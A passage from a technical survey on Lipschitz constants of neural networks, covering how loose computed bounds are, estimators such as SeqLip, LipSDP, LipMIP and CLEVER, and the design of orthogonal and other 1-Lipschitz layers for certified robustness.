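Reinforcement learning gave the clearest test of this explanation. Agents often train a network to predict future reward, using targets that come partly from the network's own predictions, so one large update can spoil the targets for the next. In 2021 Florin Gogianu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to a single layer of such a network on Atari games. This raised a fairly simple agent, Categorical DQN, to the level of Rainbow, which combines several improvements. They recovered most of the gain when they rescaled only the parameter updates and left the layer's output unnormalised, so the benefit came mainly from the size of the updates rather than from a smoother function.

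In the same year Johan Bjorck, Carla Gomes and Kilian Weinberger studied simulated robot control, where simply enlarging the networks had made training unstable. The policy network in these agents learns from gradients that pass through the reward-predicting network. Spectral normalisation limited these gradients enough for larger networks to train stably and perform better.

Later work has sought the same benefit with other constraints. In 2024 Alex Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each layer's largest singular value near 1, so that a network trained on a long sequence of tasks can still learn new ones. SimbaV2, a 2025 reinforcement-learning design by Hojoon Lee and colleagues, keeps weight vectors and internal activations at a fixed length instead of controlling the spectral norm.

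## How loose the computed bounds are: work since 2018

Spectral normalisation and projection both limit a network's product bound, and any certificate based on a correctly computed bound is valid. The further the bound lies above the true Lipschitz constant, the smaller the radius it certifies. In small networks, where researchers can measure both, the product bound is about five times the true constant with four layers and about a thousand times with ten. Other estimators reduce this gap, but the more accurate ones take much longer to compute.

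### Two sources of slack

In a two-layer network with weight matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) and a ReLU between them, each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the network multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and then by 0.1, and the second by 0.1 and then by 10. It returns positive coordinates unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is 100 times too high because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretches.

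Slack also arises when units are switched off. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

has one input and two hidden units. Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, −1). Both have a spectral norm of √2, and the directions match perfectly, so the product bound is 2. But the first unit is on only when x is above 1, and the second only when x is below −1. They are never on together, so the slope never exceeds 1. If we change both biases from −1 to 1, both units are on between −1 and 1, and the slope there is 2. The product bound is the same for both networks because it does not depend on the biases.

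The product bound gets looser with depth, since every pair of neighbouring layers can add another factor. Scaman and Virmaux calculated this factor for layers that each have one dominant singular value and random singular directions. Suppose a change leaves one layer along the unit vector u, and the next layer responds only to the part of it along the unit vector v. Two random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so almost none of the change would pass through without a ReLU. The ReLU can let more through by switching off every unit where u and v have opposite signs. The fraction that passes is then the sum of the positive products of their coordinates, which tends to 1/π, or about 0.32, as the dimension grows. The product bound is therefore too high by a factor of at least about π for each activation layer, or about 97 for a network with five weight matrices and four activation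 layers.

Scaman and Virmaux measured how loose the bounds are for trained networks by fitting ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to a function of two variables. With only two inputs, a fine grid search finds the steepest slope almost exactly. The section on bounds across layers explains their estimator, SeqLip.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
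|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth grew from four to seven layers, the true Lipschitz constant hardly changed, but the product bound rose ninefold. The bound overestimates the constant by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per activation layer. This is less than π because trained layers have neither random directions nor a single dominant singular value.

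### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A network that adds up its hidden units shows where the difficulty lies:

f(x) = ReLU(r₁·x) + ReLU(r₂·x) + … + ReLU(rₙ·x).

The network's gradient at x is the sum of the vectors r for the units that are on. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs at some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector we can get by adding up a subset of the r's. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ subsets.

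Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for networks of this form. Finding the longest sum is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved the stronger result that even a good approximation is hard to compute, by relating the constant to the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected. Every practical estimator is therefore loose, slow or without a guarantee.

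### Bounds across layers

The Jacobian of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between each pair, where the zeros mark the units that are off. SeqLip searches all on/off patterns, including any that no input produces, for the one that maximises the norm of this product. To keep the search manageable, it splits the product into one smaller problem per activation layer. Each weight matrix between two activation layers contributes the square roots of its singular values to the problems on both sides. The product of the separate maxima is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

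With 20 units per layer, a computer can try all 1,048,576 patterns. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the exact answer wherever they could check it. But gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum, so the result may be too low to be an upper bound. On a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, this method lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000, while the steepest slope they found was 108. On AlexNet, it lowered the bound from 36.2 million to 5.45 million.

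Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bounded all the layers together. Their method, LipSDP, uses one fact about each activation: between any two points, the slope of ReLU or tanh is at least 0 and at most 1. If the input to a unit changes by z and its output by h, then

h(z − h) ≥ 0.

This is enough to prove that the network with diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) has a constant of 1. Let two inputs differ by a₁ and a₂ in their coordinates, and let the outputs of the hidden units differ by h₁ and h₂. The slope rule gives h₁(10a₁ − h₁) ≥ 0 and h₂(0.1a₂ − h₂) ≥ 0, and the final outputs differ by 0.1h₁ and 10h₂. Multiplying out confirms that

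a₁² − (0.1h₁)² = 0.02 h₁(10a₁ − h₁) + (a₁ − 0.1h₁)²

a₂² − (10h₂)² = 200 h₂(0.1a₂ − h₂) + (a₂ − 10h₂)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the change in the output is never longer than the change in the input.

The proof depends on choosing the multipliers 0.02 and 200. LipSDP searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable constant. The proof requires that a quadratic expression is never negative, which means that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising the constant under this condition is a semidefinite programme, a type of problem that standard software solves in polynomial time.

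LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for every unit, and LipSDP-Layer uses one for each layer. On this example, LipSDP-Neuron gives the exact answer, 1, but LipSDP-Layer gives about 50 because no single multiplier suits both units. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which added a rule for every pair of units and was meant to be the most accurate version.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that LipSDP-Network can give a bound below the true Lipschitz constant. The counterexample is a small tanh network that closely follows a cosine curve, so its constant is about 1, yet the method accepts any bound above zero. The pair rule assumes that if one unit's input rises more than another's, its output does too. This fails when one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, because the first output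 stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The other two versions of LipSDP are sound.

LipSDP does not use the biases either, and it allows every unit its full slope at the same time. For the network with two units that are never on together, it therefore gives 2, no better than the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues treated the norm of the product of all the weight matrices as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and concluded from the small gap that their bounds nearly equal the true constant. That norm is a lower bound when some input switches on every unit, but not always. For the two-unit network it is 2, while the true constant is 1. In general, the norm is only a lower limit on the bound LipSDP can give.

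On MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues timed it on a nine-core processor:

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500 units | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 1,000 units | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 units | 735 s | 473 s |
| 50 hidden layers of 100 units | 87 s | 26 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 units | 708 s | 216 s |

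Making the single layer six times wider made LipSDP-Neuron 141 times slower. Bounds for the deep networks were computed by splitting each network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which makes the overall bound somewhat looser at each split.

Later work has mostly tried to make the semidefinite programme smaller. Its matrix links each layer only to the next, so most of its entries are zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this pattern to replace the single large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This leaves the bound unchanged and saves more computation in deeper networks. In 2024 Zi Wang and colleagues turned LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem that PyTorch can solve with ordinary gradient steps, and ran it on networks trained on ImageNet. In the same year Yuezhu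 Xu and S. Sivaranjani processed the network one layer at a time, and a faster version of their method replaces the semidefinite programmes with explicit formulas. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP-based methods as generally "still much less scalable" than the product bound.

### Exact, local and sampled constants

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the exact constant within a bounded region of inputs. It gives each ReLU a variable a, equal to 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and writes the whole of backpropagation as linear rules. The hard step is multiplying a quantity y by a. If y lies between l and u, then z = ya follows from

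la ≤ z ≤ ua and y − u(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

These rules force z to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal y when a is 1. A solver for mixed-integer programmes, in which some variables must be whole numbers, then finds the largest possible gradient norm. Since the rules include the biases, LipMIP gives the correct answer, 1, for the two-unit network above.

LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. It measures distance by the sum of the coordinate changes or by the largest one, not by Euclidean distance. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to work for the largest image classifiers, and see it partly as a reference for measuring the errors of faster estimators. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic constraints as well as whole-number variables. Its programmes give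 lower and upper bounds, and the paper gives conditions under which these bounds are exact.

Restricting the region can also make semidefinite methods more accurate. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound the constant around one chosen input, using constraints that describe ReLU more precisely than the slope rule does. They also give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Their semidefinite programmes become intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. This can work because any unit that stays on or off throughout the neighbourhood is linear there.

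*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, which gives up the guarantee in return for speed. For an image x₀ it estimates how far an attacker must move before one class overtakes another:

1. Define g as the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other class.
2. Draw batches of random points within a distance R of x₀, compute the gradient of g at each point, and record the greatest gradient length in each batch.
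3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes the maxima of quantities that have an upper limit, to these recorded lengths. The fitted upper limit is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide g(x₀) by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

CLEVER needs only gradients, so it works on large networks. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet. But the random points CLEVER samples can miss a narrow steep region, as they can with a gradient penalty, and the estimated Lipschitz constant is then too low. A CLEVER score is therefore an estimate of robustness, not a certificate.

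### Upper and lower bounds during training

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Grigory Khromov and Sidak Pal Singh tracked bounds on the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks, including large ones, during training. They used the product bound as the upper bound and the largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs as the lower bound.

The first experiments used networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 signals of 40 numbers each. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. The constant before training is therefore a poor predictor of the constant afterwards, even in a very wide network.

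In deep networks, the gap between the upper and lower bounds became very large. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the product bound was around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap then widened to about 40 orders of magnitude. (The attention section covers a transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴.) In small fully connected networks, the upper bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3 and the lower bound as depth squared. A vision transformer has no finite upper bound, so only a lower bound could be computed.

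Several tests suggest that the true constant stays close to the lower bound, at least near the data:

- On a two-dimensional problem with three classes, the lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound 389.1. The steepest slope at a million points covering the whole area was 144.2, and searching an area four times as large gave the same figure. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, where some training points lie.
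- On MNIST1D, Khromov and Singh added the test data and a million mixtures of pairs of examples. The largest slope was still much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.
- For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they averaged pairs from the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The Jacobian norms at these new points were larger, but by less than a factor of two.
- Searching near the training images for adversarial examples changed the lower bound by only a few per cent in small convolutional networks, and in some of them lowered it.

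Scaman and Virmaux's two-variable networks provide independent support. The steepest slope at the data points was between 4.4 and 10.0, and a grid search found slopes at most 1.7 times as steep. The product bound was up to 1,126 times the steepest slope found on the grid. The evidence is weaker for larger networks, because nobody can search an image space of 150,528 dimensions on a grid. Khromov and Singh therefore make their claim about an "effective" constant, the steepest slope on and around realistic inputs, which does not provide the proved upper bound that a certificate needs.

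The lower bound also depended on width in a way that matched performance on new data. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one run at each width gave:

| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The number of parameters passes the number of training images, 50,000, between widths 11 and 12. Around this point a network is just able to fit every example, and it does so with a very steep function. Wider networks can fit the same data more smoothly. The test loss rose and fell in the same way, a pattern known as double descent. On CIFAR-100 the upper bound also followed this pattern, but for fully connected networks on MNIST1D the upper bound started rising again at the largest widths.

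Khromov and Singh found a similar turning point with label noise. As they randomly shuffled more of the labels, the lower bound rose until the network could no longer memorise the wrong ones, and then fell. Training with Adam gave much higher bounds than training with plain stochastic gradient descent. Adding the lower bound to the loss as a penalty lowered the test loss but hardly changed the upper bound, so a network can become smoother on its data without a matching drop in the product bound.

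One measurement of the lower bound on all of ImageNet requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows, and takes almost as much computation as a full training run. For ResNet-50, Khromov and Singh used a sample of 200,000 images. In a check on ResNet-18, a sample of that size underestimated the full-dataset value by about 10%.

### Global or local constants as a target

A certificate based on a global constant uses the steepest slope anywhere, even if it occurs far from any realistic image. A local constant leaves out such regions but must be recomputed for every input.

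In theory, using a global Lipschitz constant need not reduce the certified radius, at least with two classes. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by some distance changes f by at most that distance, so f has a global constant of 1. The certificate for x is then |f(x)|, the exact distance from x to the boundary, and no local method can certify a larger radius.

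A network also has to be able to represent this function with a tight bound, and in 2018 Todd Huster, Cho-Yu Jason Chiang and Ritu Chadha found a basic obstacle. They argued that the Lipschitz constant could in principle be used to make networks robust, but that existing ways of computing it were too limited. Their example was the absolute value function. If one class is the numbers between −1 and 1 and the other is all other numbers, the ideal f is |x| − 1. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both of its layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

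Every ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound above 1. If the bound were 1, the slope could reach 1 or −1 only where no ReLU blocked any part of a change passing through the network. Since |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, the ReLUs could never affect the slope, so it would be the same for all x and the function would be a straight line. This limit comes from combining ReLU with the product bound, so a different activation can remove it.

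Defenders of the computed bounds usually reply that the loosest ones come from networks trained without regard to the bound. Such training does nothing to tighten it, because a layer can stretch a direction that the next layer ignores without raising the loss. If training limits the bound, that stretching uses up part of the limit and leaves less for separating the classes. The evidence partly supports this, since Tsuzuku and colleagues got by far the largest certified radii in their comparison by including the bound in training.

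Pauli and colleagues trained networks using the tighter semidefinite bound instead. They keep two copies of the weights, one updated to reduce the loss and one that always satisfies the chosen Lipschitz bound, and repeatedly pull the two together. Each round requires solving a semidefinite programme, so, like LipSDP, the method is hard to scale to large networks.

Limiting the product bound can still leave it loose, as it did for the normalised random layers in the previous section. Orthogonal layers avoid this looseness.

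## Layers built to be 1-Lipschitz, 2017 to 2025

Limiting every spectral norm to 1 can leave a network's Lipschitz constant far below 1, because each layer's smaller singular values shrink changes in its input. ReLU shrinks them further by switching units off. Since 2017 researchers have designed layers that shrink these changes less. Some preserve their length exactly, and others add a shortcut around the weights while keeping the layer 1-Lipschitz.

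### Why ReLU networks lose slope

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) explained the loss by following the gradient backwards through the network. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix and by the slope of each activation. If the matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and the activations are ReLUs, whose slopes are 0 or 1, none of these steps can lengthen the gradient. The network therefore has slope 1 at an input only if every step preserves the gradient's length, a property called gradient norm preservation.

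The previous section showed that a ReLU network with a product bound of 1 cannot compute |x|. Anil and colleagues proved a more general result for activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slope at most 1, such as ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. If a network with these activations has one output, spectral norms of at most 1 and slope 1 almost everywhere, it is a linear function plus a constant.

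The proof starts at the last layer. Let wᵢ be the weight from hidden unit i to the output, and dᵢ the slope of that unit's activation. Passing back through the activation reduces the gradient's squared length by

Σ (1 − dᵢ²) wᵢ².

This sum must be zero, so each unit either has slope 1 or has no effect on the output. The last activation then does nothing, and the last two weight matrices merge into one. Repeating the argument removes every activation.

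To measure the loss of slope, Anil and colleagues chose pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is 1 and whose best critic is a cone with slope 1. They trained norm-constrained networks as critics, so an estimate of 1 means the network learned the cone. MaxMin and FullSort are the sorting activations described below.

| Input dimension | Depth | ReLU | MaxMin | FullSort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
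| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the ReLU critic by a constant does not fix it, because the critic also has the wrong shape. A ReLU classifier trained on MNIST with a Lipschitz limit of 10 had a steepest slope closer to 8 on the training data. Up to about 10% of its units were on for every training image, so they passed the gradient through in full but added no non-linearity.

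### Activations that sort

GroupSort acts on several units at once, so the theorem does not apply to it. It divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every gradient. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin because it returns the larger value and then the smaller one. Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed the same function in 2016 under another name. FullSort puts the whole layer in one group.

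A MaxMin network can compute |x| with two weight matrices of spectral norm 1. The first sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second matrix is the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Anil and colleagues showed that FullSort and MaxMin networks can represent the same functions. FullSort networks need fewer layers for some of these functions but are often harder to train. A dedicated implementation of MaxMin runs about as fast as ReLU.

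### From a penalty to exact orthogonality

Sorting preserves the gradient's length through the activations, but the weight matrices must preserve it too. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has slope 1 almost everywhere, we can set every singular value of every weight matrix to 1 without changing the function. A square weight matrix W is then orthogonal, meaning WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. A rectangular matrix can satisfy either WᵀW = I or WWᵀ = I.

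Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, encouraged this with a penalty proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I. Minimising it fully after every training step would take too long, so they take one small step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which moves it towards 1 from either side. The CIFAR experiments used β = 0.0003. If the gradient of the loss keeps pushing σ upwards, σ settles above 1, where the two effects cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the example gradient push of 0.0005 from the weight decay section, σ settles at about 1.07, and ten such layers have a product bound of about 2. With a push ten times as strong, σ settles at 1.46 and the product bound is about 45.

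In practice the method kept the weight matrices of fully connected networks close to orthogonal. Cisse and colleagues found their singular values tightly concentrated around 1, while weight decay left many near zero. In the third hidden layer, 99% of the variance of the activations lay in 0.5% of the dimensions with weight decay and in 82% of the dimensions in the Parseval network. Anil and colleagues warn that with such a small β the matrices can stay far from orthogonal, especially if training stops early.

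Residual layers need a separate change because adding a 1-Lipschitz layer's input to its output can double the distance between two inputs. Parseval networks use αx + (1 − α)g(x) with a learned α between 0 and 1, which is 1-Lipschitz whenever g is. Under a one-step attack of moderate strength on CIFAR-100, a Parseval network was 55.4% accurate and an ordinary one was 44.6% accurate. This result does not guarantee either network's accuracy under stronger attacks.

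Anil and colleagues made the constraint nearly exact by orthogonalising the matrix inside the network on every forward pass. Training updates a free matrix, the layer uses its orthogonalised version, and backpropagation runs through the conversion. They used an iteration published by Björck and Bowie in 1971:

W ← (3/2)W − (1/2)WWᵀW.

This is the Parseval step with β = 0.5, repeated until it converges. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. Each round multiplies a value by at most 1.5, so small values take longer, and 0.01 needs about eleven rounds to get near 1. Dividing W by its spectral norm first guarantees convergence if none of the singular values is zero. About 15 rounds are usually enough, but Anil and colleagues found they could use two or three during training and 15 or more at the end.

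Their estimates of the Wasserstein distance between MNIST images and generated ones show how much each change contributes. Every estimate is a lower bound, so a higher one is closer to the true distance.

| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Björck iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 |

Spectral normalisation allows every singular value to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens in training.

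Two formulas produce an orthogonal matrix directly from a free matrix θ. Both use A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The matrix exponential is

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. For a 2×2 example, let A have rows (0, −t) and (t, 0). Then A² = −t²I, and the even and odd powers add up to

exp(A) = cos(t) I + (sin(t)/t) A,

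which has rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t) and rotates the plane by the angle t. A program has to stop the series somewhere. With t = 1, stopping after A² leaves a matrix that stretches every vector by 1.118, while stopping after A⁵ reduces this to 1.0009.

The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, needs a matrix inverse but no series. Transposing it swaps I − A with I + A, so its transpose is again its inverse. For the same 2×2 matrix it rotates by twice the arctangent of t, in the other direction, so no finite t gives a half turn. More generally, Luo and colleagues state that the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. The exponential can produce a half turn but never a mirror reflection, because a continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects exp(A) to the identity.

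The optimiser can also keep the weights orthogonal. It starts from an orthogonal matrix, removes the part of each gradient that would break the constraint, and moves along a curve of orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no such update rule that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt, covered in the next section, uses this kind of optimiser and replaces learned kernels with shifts of the image.

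### Orthogonal convolutions

Orthogonalising a convolution is harder because its full matrix can have billions of entries, and the nearest orthogonal matrix is in general a convolution with a kernel as large as the image.

Reshaped kernel orthogonalisation (RKO) reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, applies the Björck iteration to it, and divides the result by 3 for a 3×3 kernel. By the patch argument from the section on spectral normalisation, this makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. But if the layer has as many output channels as input channels, the root mean square of its singular values is only 1/3, so a typical input loses two thirds of its length. When the stride equals the kernel size, the patches do not overlap, so RKO needs no division and the layer is exactly orthogonal. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) used RKO for most of the convolutions in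 an object detector.

Qiyang Li and colleagues found a way to build small, exactly orthogonal kernels in 2019. Their method, BCOP, composes very small orthogonal convolutions. Let P be a matrix that projects the channels at each pixel onto some subspace, and let Q = I − P project onto everything perpendicular to it. The layer

yᵢ = Pxᵢ + Qxᵢ₊₁

leaves one part of the signal in place and moves the other part by one pixel. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the whole image keeps its length. Two such steps along each axis and one orthogonal matrix acting on the channels combine into a single 3×3 kernel. The learnable parameters are five matrices, which the Björck iteration turns into the projections and the orthogonal matrix. Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), from 2025, composes a BCOP kernel with an RKO kernel whose size equals its stride, so it also covers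 strided convolutions.

Other methods work in Fourier space, on the small matrices, one per frequency, that make up a convolution with wrap-around edges. The convolution is orthogonal when each of these matrices is. (The matrices are complex, so the transpose also conjugates the entries.) Three methods differ in the formula they apply at each frequency:

- Trockman and Kolter (2021) use the Cayley transform.
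- LOT (2022) uses θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), the nearest orthogonal matrix to θ.
- BRO (2025) uses I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the perpendicular vectors alone. Here θ must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ would always give −I. The matrix to invert is therefore smaller than in the other two methods.

The resulting kernels are as large as the image, so even after training these layers compute the convolution in Fourier space. They transform the input, multiply at each frequency and transform back.

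Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), proposed by Singla and Feizi in 2021, applies the matrix exponential to the whole convolution without writing out its matrix. It makes the kernel K skew-symmetric by subtracting a copy with the input and output channels swapped and the spatial axes reversed. It then computes

x + K∗x + K∗K∗x/2 + …,

where ∗ is convolution, so each further term takes one more ordinary convolution. The original version used six iterations, and the error from stopping there is small only if K has a small norm, so SOC normalises K first. The proofs assume wrap-around edges, but the published code pads with zeros. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, call the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine. If every convolution in the series pads with zeros, though, the matrix being exponentiated is still skew-symmetric, and the full series is still orthogonal.

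### Rescaled and residual layers

Exact orthogonality is not necessary for a useful 1-Lipschitz layer. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, divide each column of W by its own number. Let G = WᵀW, and let dᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. Their layer, AOL, divides column i by √dᵢ. It is 1-Lipschitz because, for any x,

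‖Wx‖² = Σ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ|(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2 = Σ dᵢxᵢ².

Substituting xᵢ = yᵢ/√dᵢ shows that the rescaled matrix sends y to a vector no longer than y.

For diag(2, 1), G is diag(4, 1), so AOL divides the columns by 2 and 1 and returns the identity, while spectral normalisation gives diag(1, 0.5). AOL makes any matrix with perpendicular columns length-preserving. When the columns overlap, the sums dᵢ are larger and the layer shrinks its input, which pushes training toward nearly perpendicular columns. For a 1000×1000 random matrix with independent entries, AOL gives a spectral norm of about 0.4. For convolutions, the sums come from convolving the kernel with itself, so the guarantee holds for any image size and needs no power iteration.

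The convex potential layer (CPL), introduced in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), puts the activation inside a residual layer:

f(x) = x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), with τ = 2/‖W‖².

Here σ is ReLU or any other non-decreasing activation with slope at most 1, and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Bounding the two terms separately would give a constant of up to 3. The minus sign and the repeated W bring it down to 1. Suppose two inputs differ by a, so the inputs to the hidden units differ by z = Wa, and let h be the change in the units' outputs. Every unit satisfies h(z − h) ≥ 0, the slope rule that LipSDP uses, so the dot product of h and z is at least ‖h‖². The outputs of the layer differ by a − τWᵀh, and

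‖a − τWᵀh‖² = ‖a‖² − 2τ h·z + τ²‖Wᵀh‖² ≤ ‖a‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖²)‖h‖².

The last term is zero for τ = 2/‖W‖² and reduces the total for any smaller positive τ, so the layer never enlarges a distance. The formula is one step of gradient descent on a convex function of x, with W and b fixed, and such a step never moves two points further apart if it is small enough.

The CPL guarantee depends on an accurate spectral norm. If power iteration returns too low a value, τ is too large and the proof fails. The SLL layer, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces the spectral norm with the AOL sums:

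f(x) = x − 2WD⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b),

where D is the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ. The proof follows the same steps, with AOL's inequality bounding the last term. The paper also derives several earlier layers, including CPL and AOL, from a single matrix inequality.

Sandwich layers, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, also include the activation. They constrain the matrices on either side of it jointly, so either matrix can have a norm above 1 while the whole layer remains 1-Lipschitz.

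### Memory and running time

The table estimates the multiplications in one forward pass during training, for a 3×3 layer with 64 channels, 32×32 images and batches of 128.

| Layer | Multiplications | Work after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 4.8 billion | one convolution |
| AOL | 20 million more | one convolution |
| BCOP, 15 Björck rounds | 50 million more | one convolution |
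| CPL or SLL | 9.7 billion | two convolutions |
| SOC, six terms | 29 billion | six convolutions |
| Cayley transform per frequency | 2.4 billion | Fourier transforms and complex products |

AOL and BCOP do their extra computation once per batch, regardless of batch size, and store an ordinary kernel after training. CPL and SLL run two convolutions per layer, but each layer also includes the activation and the skip connection.

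The Fourier methods need fewer multiplications than the table might suggest, but they use complex arithmetic, which graphics processors handle less efficiently than small real convolutions. Memory is the larger problem. The ordinary kernel holds 36,864 numbers, while the matrices for all frequencies hold about 4 million at 32×32 pixels and about 200 million at 224×224. In 32-bit precision, the latter take up roughly 0.8 gigabytes for one layer.

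SOC uses a lot of memory during training because backpropagation needs the intermediate image from every term of the series. Brau and colleagues say that SOC's weights cannot be stored for later use, so the layer has to compute the whole series for every input. Boissin and colleagues remove this limit by combining the terms into one kernel per update. This kernel is larger than the original, so the gain in speed is modest, but the layer stores only one intermediate image.

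In 2024 Prach, Brau and colleagues compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of many of these layers. Brau and colleagues cite that comparison to support their claim that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance in practice. They do not rank the methods, because the best choice depends on the available memory, the architecture and the radius to certify.

Orthogonium, a PyTorch library, provides the best measurement of how much computation time a careful implementation adds. Boissin and colleagues report that its AOC layer takes at most 1.13 times as long as a plain convolution on ImageNet, at a batch size of 256. The layer avoids Fourier transforms and runs a single standard convolution with a precomputed kernel.

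Testing for the library also revealed that published code for the Householder activation, an alternative to MaxMin, lacked a factor of 1/√2, which made the activation's Lipschitz constant √2. Ten such activations raise the product bound from 1 to 32. The library's tests allow singular values to differ from 1 by between 0.0001 and 0.005, depending on the method. If 50 layers all had a norm of 1.005, the product bound would be 1.28.

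Every other part of the network must also be 1-Lipschitz. Orthogonium replaces batch normalisation with layers that subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. In their detector, Lébé and colleagues replaced most of the max-pooling with pooling that takes the Euclidean norm of each window instead of its largest value. They kept one max-pooling layer with overlapping 3×3 windows, which multiplies the bound by 3. They also had to train from scratch because pretrained weights do not satisfy the orthogonality constraint.

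### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

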